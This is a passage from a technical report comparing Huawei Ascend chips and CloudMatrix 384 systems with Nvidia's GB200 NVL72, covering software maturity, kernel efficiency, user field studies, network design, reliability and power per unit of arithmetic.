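The profile of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *SLAI T-Rex* gives an idea of the performance lost. One training step launched 206,503 kernels on the profiled chips. Of these, 58% finished in under 20 microseconds, and together they took up only 2.2% of the computing time. Converting numbers between formats took 40,063 launches and 6% of the time. Matrix multiplication is most of the arithmetic, but everything else took two-thirds of the time.

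The serving plugin, vLLM-Ascend, is a separate program that replaces large parts of vLLM, so a feature that works on Nvidia may arrive later on Ascend or work only in some combinations.

### Why the older chips are hard to program

If the library lacks a fast kernel, someone has to write one, usually in Huawei's language Ascend C. For a matrix multiplication, the program copies blocks of both matrices from HBM into one on-chip buffer, then into two smaller ones that feed the matrix unit. The result goes into another buffer and then back to HBM. The vector units use a separate buffer. The programmer has to choose block sizes that fit the buffers and schedule each transfer so that the next block arrives while the chip is still calculating with the previous one.

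In *AscendOptimizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that a complete operator consists of two programs. One runs on the host CPU and sets how the data is divided, and the other runs on the Ascend chip and does the calculation. Each limits what the other can do, and a small change in block size can stop a fast combination from running at all.

Even the width of a matrix affects speed. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *CANN Bench*, a Huawei test suite, that the 910B2 moves data fastest in rows whose length is a multiple of 512 bytes, or 256 numbers in BF16. A row of 1,024 numbers fits exactly, while a row of 1,000 leaves a remainder that the chip must move more slowly.

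CUDA programmers also have to learn to organise work differently. In CUDA's SIMT style, each thread can fetch data from its own address, and the hardware switches to other threads while some wait for memory. The vector units of the 910 series instead use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction processes a block of numbers that the program has already arranged in a buffer.

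SIMD suits regular layers, but DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention reads scattered pieces of earlier text. In the V4-Pro profile, the kernel for this attention's backward pass kept the vector arithmetic busy only 9.5% of the time. On the same chips, the kernel that multiplies matrices for the experts kept the matrix units busy about 95% of the time.

Programmers also have few examples to copy. Wu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three AI models from 2025 wrote a working kernel at the first attempt 44% to 53% of the time in CUDA, but only 0.7% to 2.1% of the time in Ascend C. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the small amount of Ascend code in the models' training data, and human newcomers have the same shortage of examples.

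The 950 removes some of these difficulties. Because it supports SIMT, methods that work for irregular operations in CUDA should carry over more easily. It also fetches memory in smaller blocks, so reading an isolated 128-byte piece of data moves only a quarter as much data as before. But developers still have to go through CANN, and the 950's new FP8 and FP4 formats need kernels that the 910 series never had. DeepSeek's attention kernel shows how fast the 950 can be when experts write the code, but there is little evidence yet from ordinary users.

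### A field study of serving models on Ascend

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, published in July 2026 by Zheng Yu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is one of the few detailed accounts by an outside user. Yu ran version 0.13 of vLLM-Ascend on one server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Each device had 64 GB of memory, so it could have been either a 910B or one die of a 910C.

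The server did two jobs, each with a mixture-of-experts model that uses sparse attention. In the first, an INT8 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded twenty other language models' answers to tens of thousands of prompts each. In the second, a version of V4-Flash with an added image reader answered questions about pictures.

Neither job worked at first, and Yu had to apply twelve patches to the plugin. Most of the faults came from combinations of features that Huawei's developers had apparently not tested. For instance, the image model was too large for eight devices, and its attention layers could not be split more than eight ways, so Yu divided the model into two pipeline stages. At the boundary between the stages, the plugin merged data streams that should have stayed separate, which corrupted the output without causing an error message. Other faults appeared only when the first real request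 arrived, after the start-up tests had passed.

Several features that speed up inference had to stay off. For the image model, Yu disabled graph capture, one method of dividing work among devices, and a kernel that combines expert calculations with communication. For the grading model, the safest setting was to turn off speculative decoding, which predicts extra tokens and was used for R1 in the CloudMatrix-Infer tests. Yu doesn't measure the slowdown, but at the 1.7 tokens per step assumed in those tests, turning off speculative decoding could cut decode speed by up to 41%. The real loss would be smaller because each step takes less time without it.

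Under sustained load, kernels sometimes tried to read memory addresses that didn't exist, which stopped the service. Yu couldn't fix this from outside the operator library and instead ran a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure, with each startup taking several minutes. If a fault occurred every two hours and each restart took five minutes, the service would be down 4% of the time.

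Throughput for the grading job peaked at about four streams of requests. At six, each stream's speed had fallen to about a fifth. If that is relative to its speed at four streams, total throughput fell by about 70%. Each stream must have sent many requests at once, because dozens were waiting when there were six streams. The four-stream peak therefore can't be compared with the 96 conversations per chip in CloudMatrix-Infer.

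Both jobs eventually ran correctly. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and it matched or beat the same model in its original software on both MMMU and a harder version. Yu concludes that most of the cost of using the chips is engineering effort rather than buying hardware. That may be true for a small installation, but the study counts patches, not working hours or money, and has no matching run on Nvidia chips. It also tested difficult models less than three months after V4's release, and an older dense model would probably have caused much less trouble.

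### How close kernels come to the hardware limit

Huawei's basic kernels are much better than these failures might suggest. *Ascend to Science*, a 2026 study of scientific computing by Xue and colleagues, measured 324 TFLOP/s per 910C die in FP16 matrix multiplication, or 85.5% of the peak. The 910B reached 259 TFLOP/s, or 88% of its peak.

Multiplying a matrix by a single vector was far slower, at 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOP/s, because of limited memory bandwidth rather than immature software. In FP32, this operation does only about half a calculation for each byte it reads, or about one if the matrix is symmetric and the chip reads only half of it. Each die has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, so the roofline limits are about 0.8 and 1.6 TFLOP/s, and the kernels came close to them.

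Other parts of the library perform less evenly. On the 910B, Huawei's FP32 matrix multiplication dropped from about 65 to 45 TFLOP/s once the matrices had more than 20,000 rows, which Xue and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of block sizes. They also simulated a quantum computer on a 910C and cut the running time from 22.2 to 11.4 seconds by merging steps so that data stayed on the chip. An Nvidia A800 took 14.3 seconds with Nvidia's own software, so the 910C was 36% slower than the A800 before the steps were merged and 25% faster afterward.

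Wu and colleagues tested how much faster 101 operators from Huawei's public code could run. Their AI agent rewrote the operators and made them 1.21 times as fast on average on a 910B2, so at least 17% of the typical running time was avoidable. The agent improved only about half of the operators, and some were simple ones that matter little in a large model.

CANN Bench has a stricter standard. It covers 53 operators in 1,060 test cases on the 910B2, and Gao and colleagues calculated the shortest possible time for each case. They divide the chip into six units that can work at the same time, two for arithmetic and four for moving data. For each way of writing the kernel, the slowest unit sets the time:

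**hardware limit = the shortest time, over all ways of writing the kernel, that the slowest unit needs at its peak rate**

A new kernel's score then depends on how it compares with Huawei's existing one:

**score = (existing time − limit) ÷ (new time − limit + existing time − limit)**

If the limit is 100 microseconds and the existing kernel takes 200, a new kernel that takes 150 scores 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67. Matching the existing kernel scores 0.5, and reaching the limit scores 1.

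Data movement sets the limit in 63% of the cases, vector arithmetic in 26% and matrix arithmetic in 11%. So a chip's advertised peak has little effect on most operators, although this count weights rare and common operators equally. The paper doesn't report how far Huawei's existing kernels are from their limits, so CANN Bench can't yet supply a software factor.

Even a complete set of kernel results wouldn't be enough to estimate a whole model's performance. The Shenzhen engineers made V4's slowest attention kernel up to 1.24 times as fast, but it took only 17% of computing time, so this saved about 3% of the total. Their near-threefold gain for the whole model also required changes to how they divided the work, scheduled communication and merged small operations. An ordinary team is more likely to lose time in these areas than in matrix multiplication.

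### The failed R2 training run

The best-known evidence against Ascend software is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model. Olcott and Wu (2025) reported on the attempt in the Financial Times in August, in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*. According to three people familiar with the matter, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after it released R1 in January. Training ran into persistent technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. The problems were the main reason for R2's delay.

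Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. That article and insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) both summarise the same Financial Times report, so neither is independent confirmation.

According to a later Tom's Hardware account, the reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. Only the last is purely a software problem. DeepSeek, a very capable team that had Huawei's help, judged the platform unfit for its main training run in mid-2025, but without a measured speed or failure rate, we can't tell how much performance it lost.

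Huawei had by then trained Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascend chips, so long runs were possible for the people who knew the system best. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 later suggested that an outside company could manage one too. DeepSeek's position is less clear. In December 2025, The Information reported that the company had used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop its next model (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). When V4 came out the following April, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips (The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*).

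The Shenzhen institute's work on V4-Pro came three months later but covered only post-training. DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens, as Tom's Hardware points out. The successes since R2 make it unreasonable to assume that large training runs on Ascend will fail, but they don't yet show that a typical lab can complete one without unusual help.

### Is the gap closing?

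*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) described CANN as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Huawei was sending teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to convert their CUDA programs and keep them running. Huawei can do this for a few large customers but not for thousands of small ones.

Support has broadened since then. Huawei now publishes operator code and CANN Bench in an open repository and accepts outside contributions. Its release-day support for V4 included the older A2 and A3 series, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*, so owners of those chips didn't have to wait for a separate port.

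Epoch AI sees a possible feedback loop between Chinese labs and Huawei. The labs are short of computing power and have good reason to tune their programs closely to Ascend. Their work exposes faults that Huawei can fix and gives Huawei's designers early knowledge of new model types. Nvidia has long benefited from a similar exchange with leading labs. DeepSeek, for example, released its serving code for the 950DT, so other companies can now use months of expert tuning.

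AI coding agents may help even more, since they can make up for the shortage of people who know Ascend C. *AscendCraft* (2026) describes a system that first writes kernels in a simpler language and then translates them. 46% of the kernels it generated were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard eager versions. In one campaign, the Shenzhen team's agent made 14 operators roughly twice as fast on average. Both results are much better than the 2% success rate of unaided models in 2025.

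But frequent software changes offset some of this progress. Yu's working setup depended on one version of the plugin, a particular set of patches and a long list of settings, and a change to any of them could silently break it. The developers also renamed the speculative decoding setting between versions. Each upgrade therefore requires repeating much of the testing.

Some portable tools also run on Ascend but use it inefficiently. The Shenzhen engineers found that kernels written in Triton, a language that works on chips from several makers, gave correct results but managed on-chip memory poorly, so they rewrote the important ones in Ascend C. CANN Bench doesn't yet cover Triton, FP8 or FP4, although Gao and colleagues plan to add all three.

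Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can, according to Epoch AI. This preference is only partly evidence about software, because Nvidia's chips are also faster, and habit and existing code matter too. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Nvidia's software is also improving, so CANN has to improve faster to catch up.

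The gap seems to close for popular models some months after release, once experts have tuned and shared the code, but it reopens when a new design arrives. For example, V4's public training recipe had a far lower MFU on the 910C than the standard frameworks had achieved with older dense models.

### A software factor for each type of user

The ranges below are judgements based on a few comparisons. Each is the share of a tuned result that a user is likely to get on the same chip.

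| User | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei or a close partner, with a model it has tuned | 0.9–1.0 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Large lab with its own kernel engineers, with a new model | 0.7–0.9 | 0.7–0.95 |
| Company using public software, with a popular model | 0.5–0.8 | 0.35–0.85 |
| Small team with an unusual model or mix of features | 0.2–0.5 | 0.1–0.35 |

The evidence is better for training, where public or standard software reached 34% of the tuned speed with V4-Pro, 74% with Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter dense model and 87% with MiniCPM5-1B. The lower end of the third row therefore suits a new mixture-of-experts model, and the upper end suits a small dense one. A large lab can recover much of the difference by rewriting the slow parts itself.

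For inference, an early report put the 910C at 60% of an H100's speed, compared with about 90% in CloudMatrix-Infer. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests a factor of about 0.67 for less mature software. Losing speculative decoding alone could lower the factor to 0.59. The bottom row is the least certain, since no published test measures it directly and some of these users will not get their model to run at all.

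With expert software, the CloudMatrix 384 in the earlier inference example handled 215 requests per second and was equivalent to about 345 H100s. A company using public software would get 0.5 to 0.8 times that throughput, or about 108 to 172 requests per second. If the same company could get 90% of the published H100 speed from Nvidia chips, its CloudMatrix would be equivalent to about 190 to 310 H100s.

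## Test whether many weaker chips match fewer stronger ones

One Ascend chip is much slower than one Blackwell GPU, so Huawei connects more of them. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that this works, describing Huawei as a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in the systems that connect them. With 5.3 times as many chips, each about a third as fast, a CloudMatrix 384 has more total compute than an NVL72.

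### The system totals

*Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) lists the figures per chip, so the sums for the GB200 NVL72 are easy to reproduce.

- **BF16 arithmetic:** 384 × 780 TFLOP/s = 300 PFLOP/s, against 72 × 2,500 = 180.
- **Memory:** 384 × 128 GB = 49.2 TB, against 72 × 192 = 13.8.
- **Memory bandwidth:** 384 × 3.2 TB/s = 1,229 TB/s, against 72 × 8 = 576.

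CloudMatrix therefore has 1.7 times the arithmetic throughput, 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but it draws about four times the power.

The arithmetic lead depends on the number format. Each halving of the bits doubles the GB200's peak, while the 910C stops at INT8.

| Format on CloudMatrix | Format on NVL72 | CloudMatrix (PFLOP/s) | NVL72 (PFLOP/s) | CloudMatrix ÷ NVL72 |
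|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 300 | 180 | 1.67 |
| INT8 | FP8 | 600 | 360 | 1.67 |
| BF16 | FP8 | 300 | 360 | 0.83 |
| INT8 | FP4 | 600 | 720 | 0.83 |
| INT8 | FP4 (GB300) | 600 | 972 | 0.62 |

Huawei leads when both systems use number formats of the same width. But a developer who trains in FP8 on Nvidia chips normally has to use BF16 on the 910C, and the NVL72 can then do 20% more arithmetic than Huawei's system, which has five times as many chips. The same happens when a service runs its model in FP4. With the newer GB300, Nvidia's advantage in FP4 is 62%.

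### The break-even point

A higher peak only helps if the system can use it. The two systems do the same amount of work when:

**CloudMatrix utilization ÷ NVL72 utilization = NVL72 peak ÷ CloudMatrix peak**

In BF16, the break-even point is 180 ÷ 300, or 60% of the NVL72's utilization. If an NVL72 runs at 40% of its peak, it delivers 72 PFLOP/s, and CloudMatrix needs only 24% of its own peak to match it. With the lowest estimate of the 910C's peak, 706 TFLOP/s, the break-even point rises to 66%. For work limited by memory bandwidth, it is 47%. For an FP4 service, it is 120%, so CloudMatrix would have to run at a higher share of its peak than the NVL72 does.

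In per-chip terms, CloudMatrix outperforms the Nvidia system if one Nvidia GPU does less than 5.3 times the work of one 910C. Most, but not all, of the inference and training results so far fall below that ratio.

| Work | Nvidia's lead per chip | One CloudMatrix, in NVL72s |
|---|---|---|
| R1 prefill, GB200 in FP8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| R1 decode, GB200 in FP8 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| R1 prefill, GB200 in FP4 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
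| R1 decode, GB200 in FP4 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| V4-Pro training, tuned | 3.0–3.2 | 1.7–1.8 |
| 505B MoE training | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| V4-Pro training, public recipe | 8.9–9.5 | 0.6 |

The training rows use a projected speed for the GB300, and the inference rows come from runs at different latencies, so the results are approximate. For expert teams, the results support SemiAnalysis's claim, especially when both systems use formats of at least eight bits. With public training software, one CloudMatrix does little more than half the work of an NVL72.

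### Why more chips are harder to keep busy

Suppose an NVL72 spends 8 ms of one step on calculation and 2 ms on communication that can't overlap with it. The step lasts 10 ms, and the chips calculate for 80% of that time. CloudMatrix has 1.67 times the NVL72's peak performance, so it finishes the calculation in 4.8 ms. If communication still takes 2 ms, the step lasts 6.8 ms. CloudMatrix is then only 1.47 times as fast as the NVL72, and its chips calculate for 71% of the time.

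If communication takes 5.2 ms, the step lasts 10 ms again and the lead disappears. The chips then calculate for 48% of the time, compared with 80% for Nvidia's. The ratio between those shares is 60%, which is the break-even point in BF16.

Whether communication takes longer depends on what the chips exchange. In a mixture-of-experts layer, each chip sends only its own share of the tokens. A 910C's link carries 0.39 TB/s, compared with 0.9 TB/s for a Blackwell GPU, but CloudMatrix has so many more links that its total bandwidth is 2.3 times as high. The 2 ms of communication could therefore shrink to 0.9 ms.

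Tensor parallelism, by contrast, splits the matrices of a single layer across several chips. The chips have to add up their partial results, and every chip needs the total. Each chip sends about the same amount of data however many take part, so the slower link increases communication time from 2 ms to 4.6 ms. The step then takes 9.4 ms, and CloudMatrix is only 6% faster than the NVL72. Engineers avoid much of this loss by splitting each layer across only a small group of chips, as they did in the tuned V4-Pro training run.

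Other losses also grow with the number of chips. Every exchange has a start-up delay that doesn't shrink when the message does, and smaller pieces of work use less of the matrix units' capacity. Each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes. If every chip has a 0.1% chance of stalling briefly in any step, a stall delays 7% of steps on 72 chips and 32% on 384.

### The Unified Bus network

Huawei's fast network, the Unified Bus, has two tiers of switches. Zuo and colleagues describe servers with eight 910Cs, four CPUs and seven first-tier switch chips. The second tier has seven separate groups of 16 switch chips, one group for each first-tier switch in a server. Each first-tier switch has one link to each of the 16 chips in its group. A second-tier chip has 48 ports, one for each server, so the design supports at most 48 × 8 = 384 accelerators.

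The links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it. Such a network is called non-blocking, because all the chips can send at once without being slowed by the switches. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth within one, and that crossing between servers adds less than a microsecond of latency.

SemiAnalysis puts each 910C's link speed at 0.35 TB/s instead of 0.39, which fits 14 links at 200 Gb/s each rather than 224.

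Twelve of the 16 racks hold 32 chips each, and the other four hold second-tier switches. Fast copper cables are too short to connect so many racks, so Huawei uses optical links between them. Epoch AI describes copper connections within each rack, but Patel and colleagues count no copper at all.

Both companies' chips communicate much more slowly with chips outside their own system. A 910C's bandwidth drops to 0.05 TB/s, about an eighth of what it has inside CloudMatrix, while a GB300's drops from 0.9 TB/s to 0.1 TB/s. Nvidia's system holds 72 chips and Huawei's holds 384, so a job that needs fast communication among 200 chips fits in one CloudMatrix but has to use the slower network between three NVL72s.

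### How fast do the experts communicate?

Zuo and colleagues timed the two exchanges in a mixture-of-experts layer: "dispatch", which sends tokens to their experts, and "combine", which brings the results back. They compared CloudMatrix with a cluster of H800s running DeepSeek's software. Each rank, meaning one 910C die or one H800 GPU, had a batch of 128.

| Exchange | Ranks | CloudMatrix (µs) | H800 cluster (µs) | CloudMatrix, GB/s per rank | H800, GB/s per rank |
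|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | 8 | 116 | 163 | 71 | 46 |
| Dispatch | 256 | 152 | 194 | 54 | 39 |
| Combine | 8 | 118 | 318 | 131 | 46 |
| Combine | 256 | 149 | 360 | 103 | 40 |

At 256 ranks, CloudMatrix completes dispatch in 22% less time than the H800 cluster and combine in 59% less. It uses 128 chips to the cluster's 256, so each chip handles twice as many tokens. Across DeepSeek-R1's 58 mixture-of-experts layers, the two exchanges would take about 17 ms per decode step on CloudMatrix and 32 ms on the H800 cluster without any overlap.

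A second result supports the same conclusion. Overlapping communication with calculation sped up decode by 6% to 9% on CloudMatrix, while SGLang's developers reported a 35% speedup on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to CloudMatrix's faster network, which leaves less waiting time to hide.

But the H800 cluster's GPUs exchanged data over a conventional network at 400 Gb/s, or 0.05 TB/s, while a Blackwell GPU's link within an NVL72 rack is 18 times as fast. The timings show that CloudMatrix beats an older kind of cluster at this task, but not whether it beats Nvidia's current system.

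At 256 ranks, dispatch used only 54 of the 196 GB/s available to each die, or 28%, and its bandwidth was a quarter lower than at 8 ranks. Zuo and colleagues call this a scalability bottleneck in the current software, so better software may speed up expert traffic considerably on the same hardware.

### Which work gains from a large system

Expert parallelism benefits most from having hundreds of chips. CloudMatrix-Infer placed one expert on each die during decode. On an NVL72, each GPU would hold three or four of R1's 256 experts. With fewer experts per chip, each chip reads fewer parameters per step and has more memory left for conversations. One 8-bit copy of R1 takes up 0.67 TB, which leaves 48.5 TB free on CloudMatrix and 13.1 TB on the NVL72.

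Link speed matters for expert traffic because each token in CloudMatrix-Infer takes up 7.5 KB in dispatch and 14 KB in combine. Epoch AI also says that slow links matter less here because expert traffic consists of small messages, 96% of them two bytes according to Huawei, but that figure presumably counts control signals.

Some large models need fewer than 384 chips. DeepSeek's December comparison of the 950DT and the B200 used groups of 64 chips, which would fit in one NVL72. For V4.1 Flash, the smaller model in that test, a domain of 384 chips may add little to expert parallelism.

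Shared caches also benefit from the Unified Bus. CloudMatrix pools the memory attached to its CPUs, and any accelerator can fetch earlier conversations from it over the bus. With 90% of input tokens already in the cache, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as without a cache. Throughput was up to 1.52 times as high over the Unified Bus as over the slower data-centre network. Services like DeepSeek's, where nearly all input tokens come from a cache, should benefit.

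Large training jobs benefit from CloudMatrix's memory capacity. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro requires 25.6 TB, not counting intermediate results. One CloudMatrix can hold that, while the same job would need at least two GB200 racks, and more in practice, with some traffic crossing the slower network between them.

A larger system is also easier to fill with small jobs. Zuo and colleagues simulated this using records of real customer requests. When jobs needed blocks of about ten chips on average, 384-chip systems kept over 94% of their chips allocated, compared with less than 91% for 224-chip systems.

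Adding chips helps much less with work that needs very fast replies. In the decode tests, a token took 24.6 ms with 24 conversations per chip and 14.9 ms with 8. Extrapolating linearly to a single conversation gives about 11 ms, so even an almost empty system would produce only about 95 tokens per second for each user. More chips can't remove the delays of passing data through every layer in turn. Work with heavy synchronisation, such as tensor parallelism over many chips, has the same problem, and the slower links delay it further.

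### Failures, optical parts, floor space and price

More chips also mean more failures. While training on H100s, Meta recorded about one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a fault would interrupt an NVL72 about once a month and a CloudMatrix every five or six days. Part of that difference comes from CloudMatrix's higher total peak. For the same BF16 peak, an operator needs 3.2 times as many 910Cs as Blackwell GPUs, and would see 3.2 times as many failures if the chips were equally reliable.

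Meta traced nearly half of its interruptions to faulty GPUs or their memory, and a faster network wouldn't have prevented those. Huawei's supporters still sometimes present large systems as a cure for such interruptions. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), an article for a Chinese technology site, cites Meta's interruptions as the limit of conventional clusters.

Optical links add parts that can fail. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers in a CloudMatrix, or 18 per chip, each rated at 400 Gb/s. Tom's Hardware gives the rating as 800 Gb/s, but 400 Gb/s fits the network better. At 2,800 Gb/s per chip, the fast network needs 2,688 links of 400 Gb/s. With one at each end, those links use 5,376 transceivers, leaving 1,536 that can serve the network between systems.

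Nvidia announced a similar design in 2022, a 256-GPU system with optical links codenamed Ranger, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

In the 2025 keynote, Xu conceded that existing optical cables weren't reliable enough for Huawei's larger systems. He said Huawei had since made optical connections 100 times as reliable, partly by detecting faults and switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. According to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a copy of Huawei's press release, the company's next system, the Atlas 960E, uses 5,500 optical engines for 4,096 chips instead of 48,000 conventional modules. Huawei expects the reduction in parts to double the time between faults and keep the system available 99.8% of the time, with about 18 hours of downtime a year. These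 are Huawei's own projections, and the system's chips aren't due until 2027.

CloudMatrix also takes up 16 racks, while the NVL72 takes up one. Each CloudMatrix rack averages 19 PFLOP/s in BF16, about a tenth of the NVL72's 180. This may not matter to an operator with a large, cheap site, but one with limited space would have to fit almost ten CloudMatrix racks to match each NVL72.

CloudMatrix provides more BF16 arithmetic per dollar than an NVL72 only if it costs less than 1.67 times as much, which is 31% of Nvidia's price per chip. If a Blackwell GPU costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes for the B300, a 910C would have to cost less than $12,500. That limit would be lower if Huawei's optics and extra switches cost more per unit of arithmetic than Nvidia's copper. A larger network doesn't necessarily raise the cost per chip. Zuo and colleagues calculate that a 192-chip system needs 28 switches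 and a 384-chip system needs 56, but the number of switches per chip stays constant only as long as two tiers of switches are enough.

### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Huawei's next system is much larger. Xu announced that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, will have up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres.

A smaller version, with 1,024 chips in cabinets of 64, is in use. A real machine was first shown publicly in July (李, *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒*, 2026), and TechNode reported in September that systems with the 950 had entered commercial use. Huawei Cloud planned to start renting out 950 clusters in China on 30 September (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026) and opened the service to foreign customers on 30 November (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing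 service to overseas markets*, 2026).

Two 2026 reports give no evidence of a working 8,192-chip system. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) gives 1,024 chips as the existing maximum. *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) says the architecture can support 8,192 chips, but the machine it describes for an October conference also had 1,024.

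The first cluster of 950DTs started up only in November, so the systems already in use by September probably had 950PRs, which have slower memory. The November cluster cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews. At Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 per 950DT, the whole sum would buy 7,500 chips, too few for a full SuperPoD.

On paper, 1,024 Ascend chips have about 2 EFLOP/s in FP4, 2.8 times as much as a GB200 NVL72. But Nvidia's Rubin version of the rack has about 2.5 EFLOP/s, so its 72 GPUs would outperform the 1,024 Ascends. The full 8,192 Ascends would equal 6.5 Rubin racks. Xu gave a similar factor of 6.7, with 56.8 times as many chips. That chip ratio is based on Nvidia's die count, and Huawei would need 114 times as many chips if counted by package.

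The network can't give every pair of chips full bandwidth at 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, the design connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a block of 1,024, and eight blocks through another layer of switches. For that top layer to be non-blocking, all 8,192 chips would need to be able to send 1 TB/s out of their block at once. Each chip would need ten 800 Gb/s links with a module at each end, or about 164,000 modules in total for this layer alone.

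Huawei therefore has to provide less bandwidth between distant chips than between neighbours. A job that spreads its traffic evenly over all eight blocks sends seven-eighths of its data outside the block it came from. If the top layer could carry a quarter of what the chips can send, each chip in that job could send only about 0.29 TB/s, less than a 910C can in CloudMatrix. Software can avoid this limit by keeping most traffic within a block, but then the job gains less from the other seven blocks.

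Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to replace that assumption. Epoch AI names two: the bandwidth between any two chips, and the bisection bandwidth, which is how much data can cross from one half of the machine to the other per second. A non-blocking network would carry 4.1 PB/s each way between the halves. Huawei's advertised 16.3 PB/s can't stand in for either figure, because it is just the number of chips, 8,192, multiplied by 2 TB/s, the two-way speed of each chip's link.

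Huawei's performance projections are also hard to interpret because Xu didn't name the number format or the model. He promised 17 times the training speed of the 384-chip system from 21 times as many chips, so each new chip would train at about 80% of a 910C's speed. If the projection is for FP8, total peak performance grows 27-fold and utilization falls by more than a third. If it is for BF16, peak performance grows only about 14-fold and utilization has to rise by about a quarter.

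*华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei simulated a 100,000-chip cluster and found 2.75 times the MFU when it was built from systems of about 4,000 chips instead of ordinary eight-chip servers. In the same speech, Huawei said that conventional clusters lose over 40% of their time to communication. Eliminating a 40% loss would raise MFU only 1.67-fold. A 2.75-fold gain requires a loss of at least 64%, or other improvements that the speech didn't mention. Eight-chip servers are also a weaker baseline than an NVL72.

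### How many systems can each company build?

A comparison between one CloudMatrix and one NVL72 doesn't account for how many of each exist. Each CloudMatrix uses as many chips as five NVL72s, and Huawei's chips are scarce. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei can't meet even domestic demand. Outperforming a single NVL72 doesn't help China much if Nvidia can build many of them for each CloudMatrix.

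But counting systems is as arbitrary as comparing them one to one, because the number of chips in a system is a design choice. Huawei also makes an air-cooled system with up to 96 chips, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to offer one with 576 GPUs in 2028. A version of Nvidia's current system with 120 GPUs would match CloudMatrix in BF16.

A million 910Cs have a BF16 peak of about 780 EFLOP/s, whether Huawei sells them as 2,604 CloudMatrix systems or as 13,889 groups of 72. That matches the peak of about 312,000 GB200 GPUs. System size affects the total compute delivered only through utilization and uptime, so a national estimate should start from the number of chips.

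## Work out the power cost

CloudMatrix 384 beats an NVL72 on total arithmetic by using more chips, and its owner pays for them again in electricity. Tom's Hardware lists 559 kW for the Huawei system and 145 kW for a GB200 NVL72. Dividing each system's BF16 peak by its power gives performance per watt:

- **CloudMatrix 384:** 300 PFLOP/s ÷ 559 kW = 0.54 TFLOP/s per watt.
- **GB200 NVL72:** 180 PFLOP/s ÷ 145 kW = 1.24 TFLOP/s per watt.

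CloudMatrix therefore draws 3.9 times the power of the NVL72 and needs 2.3 times as much for each unit of arithmetic. Patel and colleagues, whose analysis Tom's Hardware was reporting, give 4.1 and 2.5. Their ratios for power per unit of memory bandwidth and capacity are 1.9 and 1.2, against 1.8 and 1.1. All four are about 6% higher, so only the power estimate can have changed. A ratio of 4.1 means that either CloudMatrix draws about 595 kW or the NVL72 draws about 136 kW.

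The number format matters more than this discrepancy. If the NVL72 runs a job in FP8 while the 910C has to use BF16, Nvidia's advantage per watt doubles to a factor of 4.6. The same happens if the NVL72 uses FP4 and the 910C uses INT8.

The newer Ascend 950DT doesn't clearly improve on the 910C. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* list about 100 kW for a cabinet of 64 chips.

| System | Watts per chip, with its share of the system | BF16 TFLOP/s per watt | 8-bit TFLOP/s (or TOPS) per watt | FP4 TFLOP/s per watt | Watts per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
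|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 1,456 | 0.54 | 1.07 | none | 455 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet (950DT) | 1,563 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.14 | 391 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2,014 | 1.24 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 252 |

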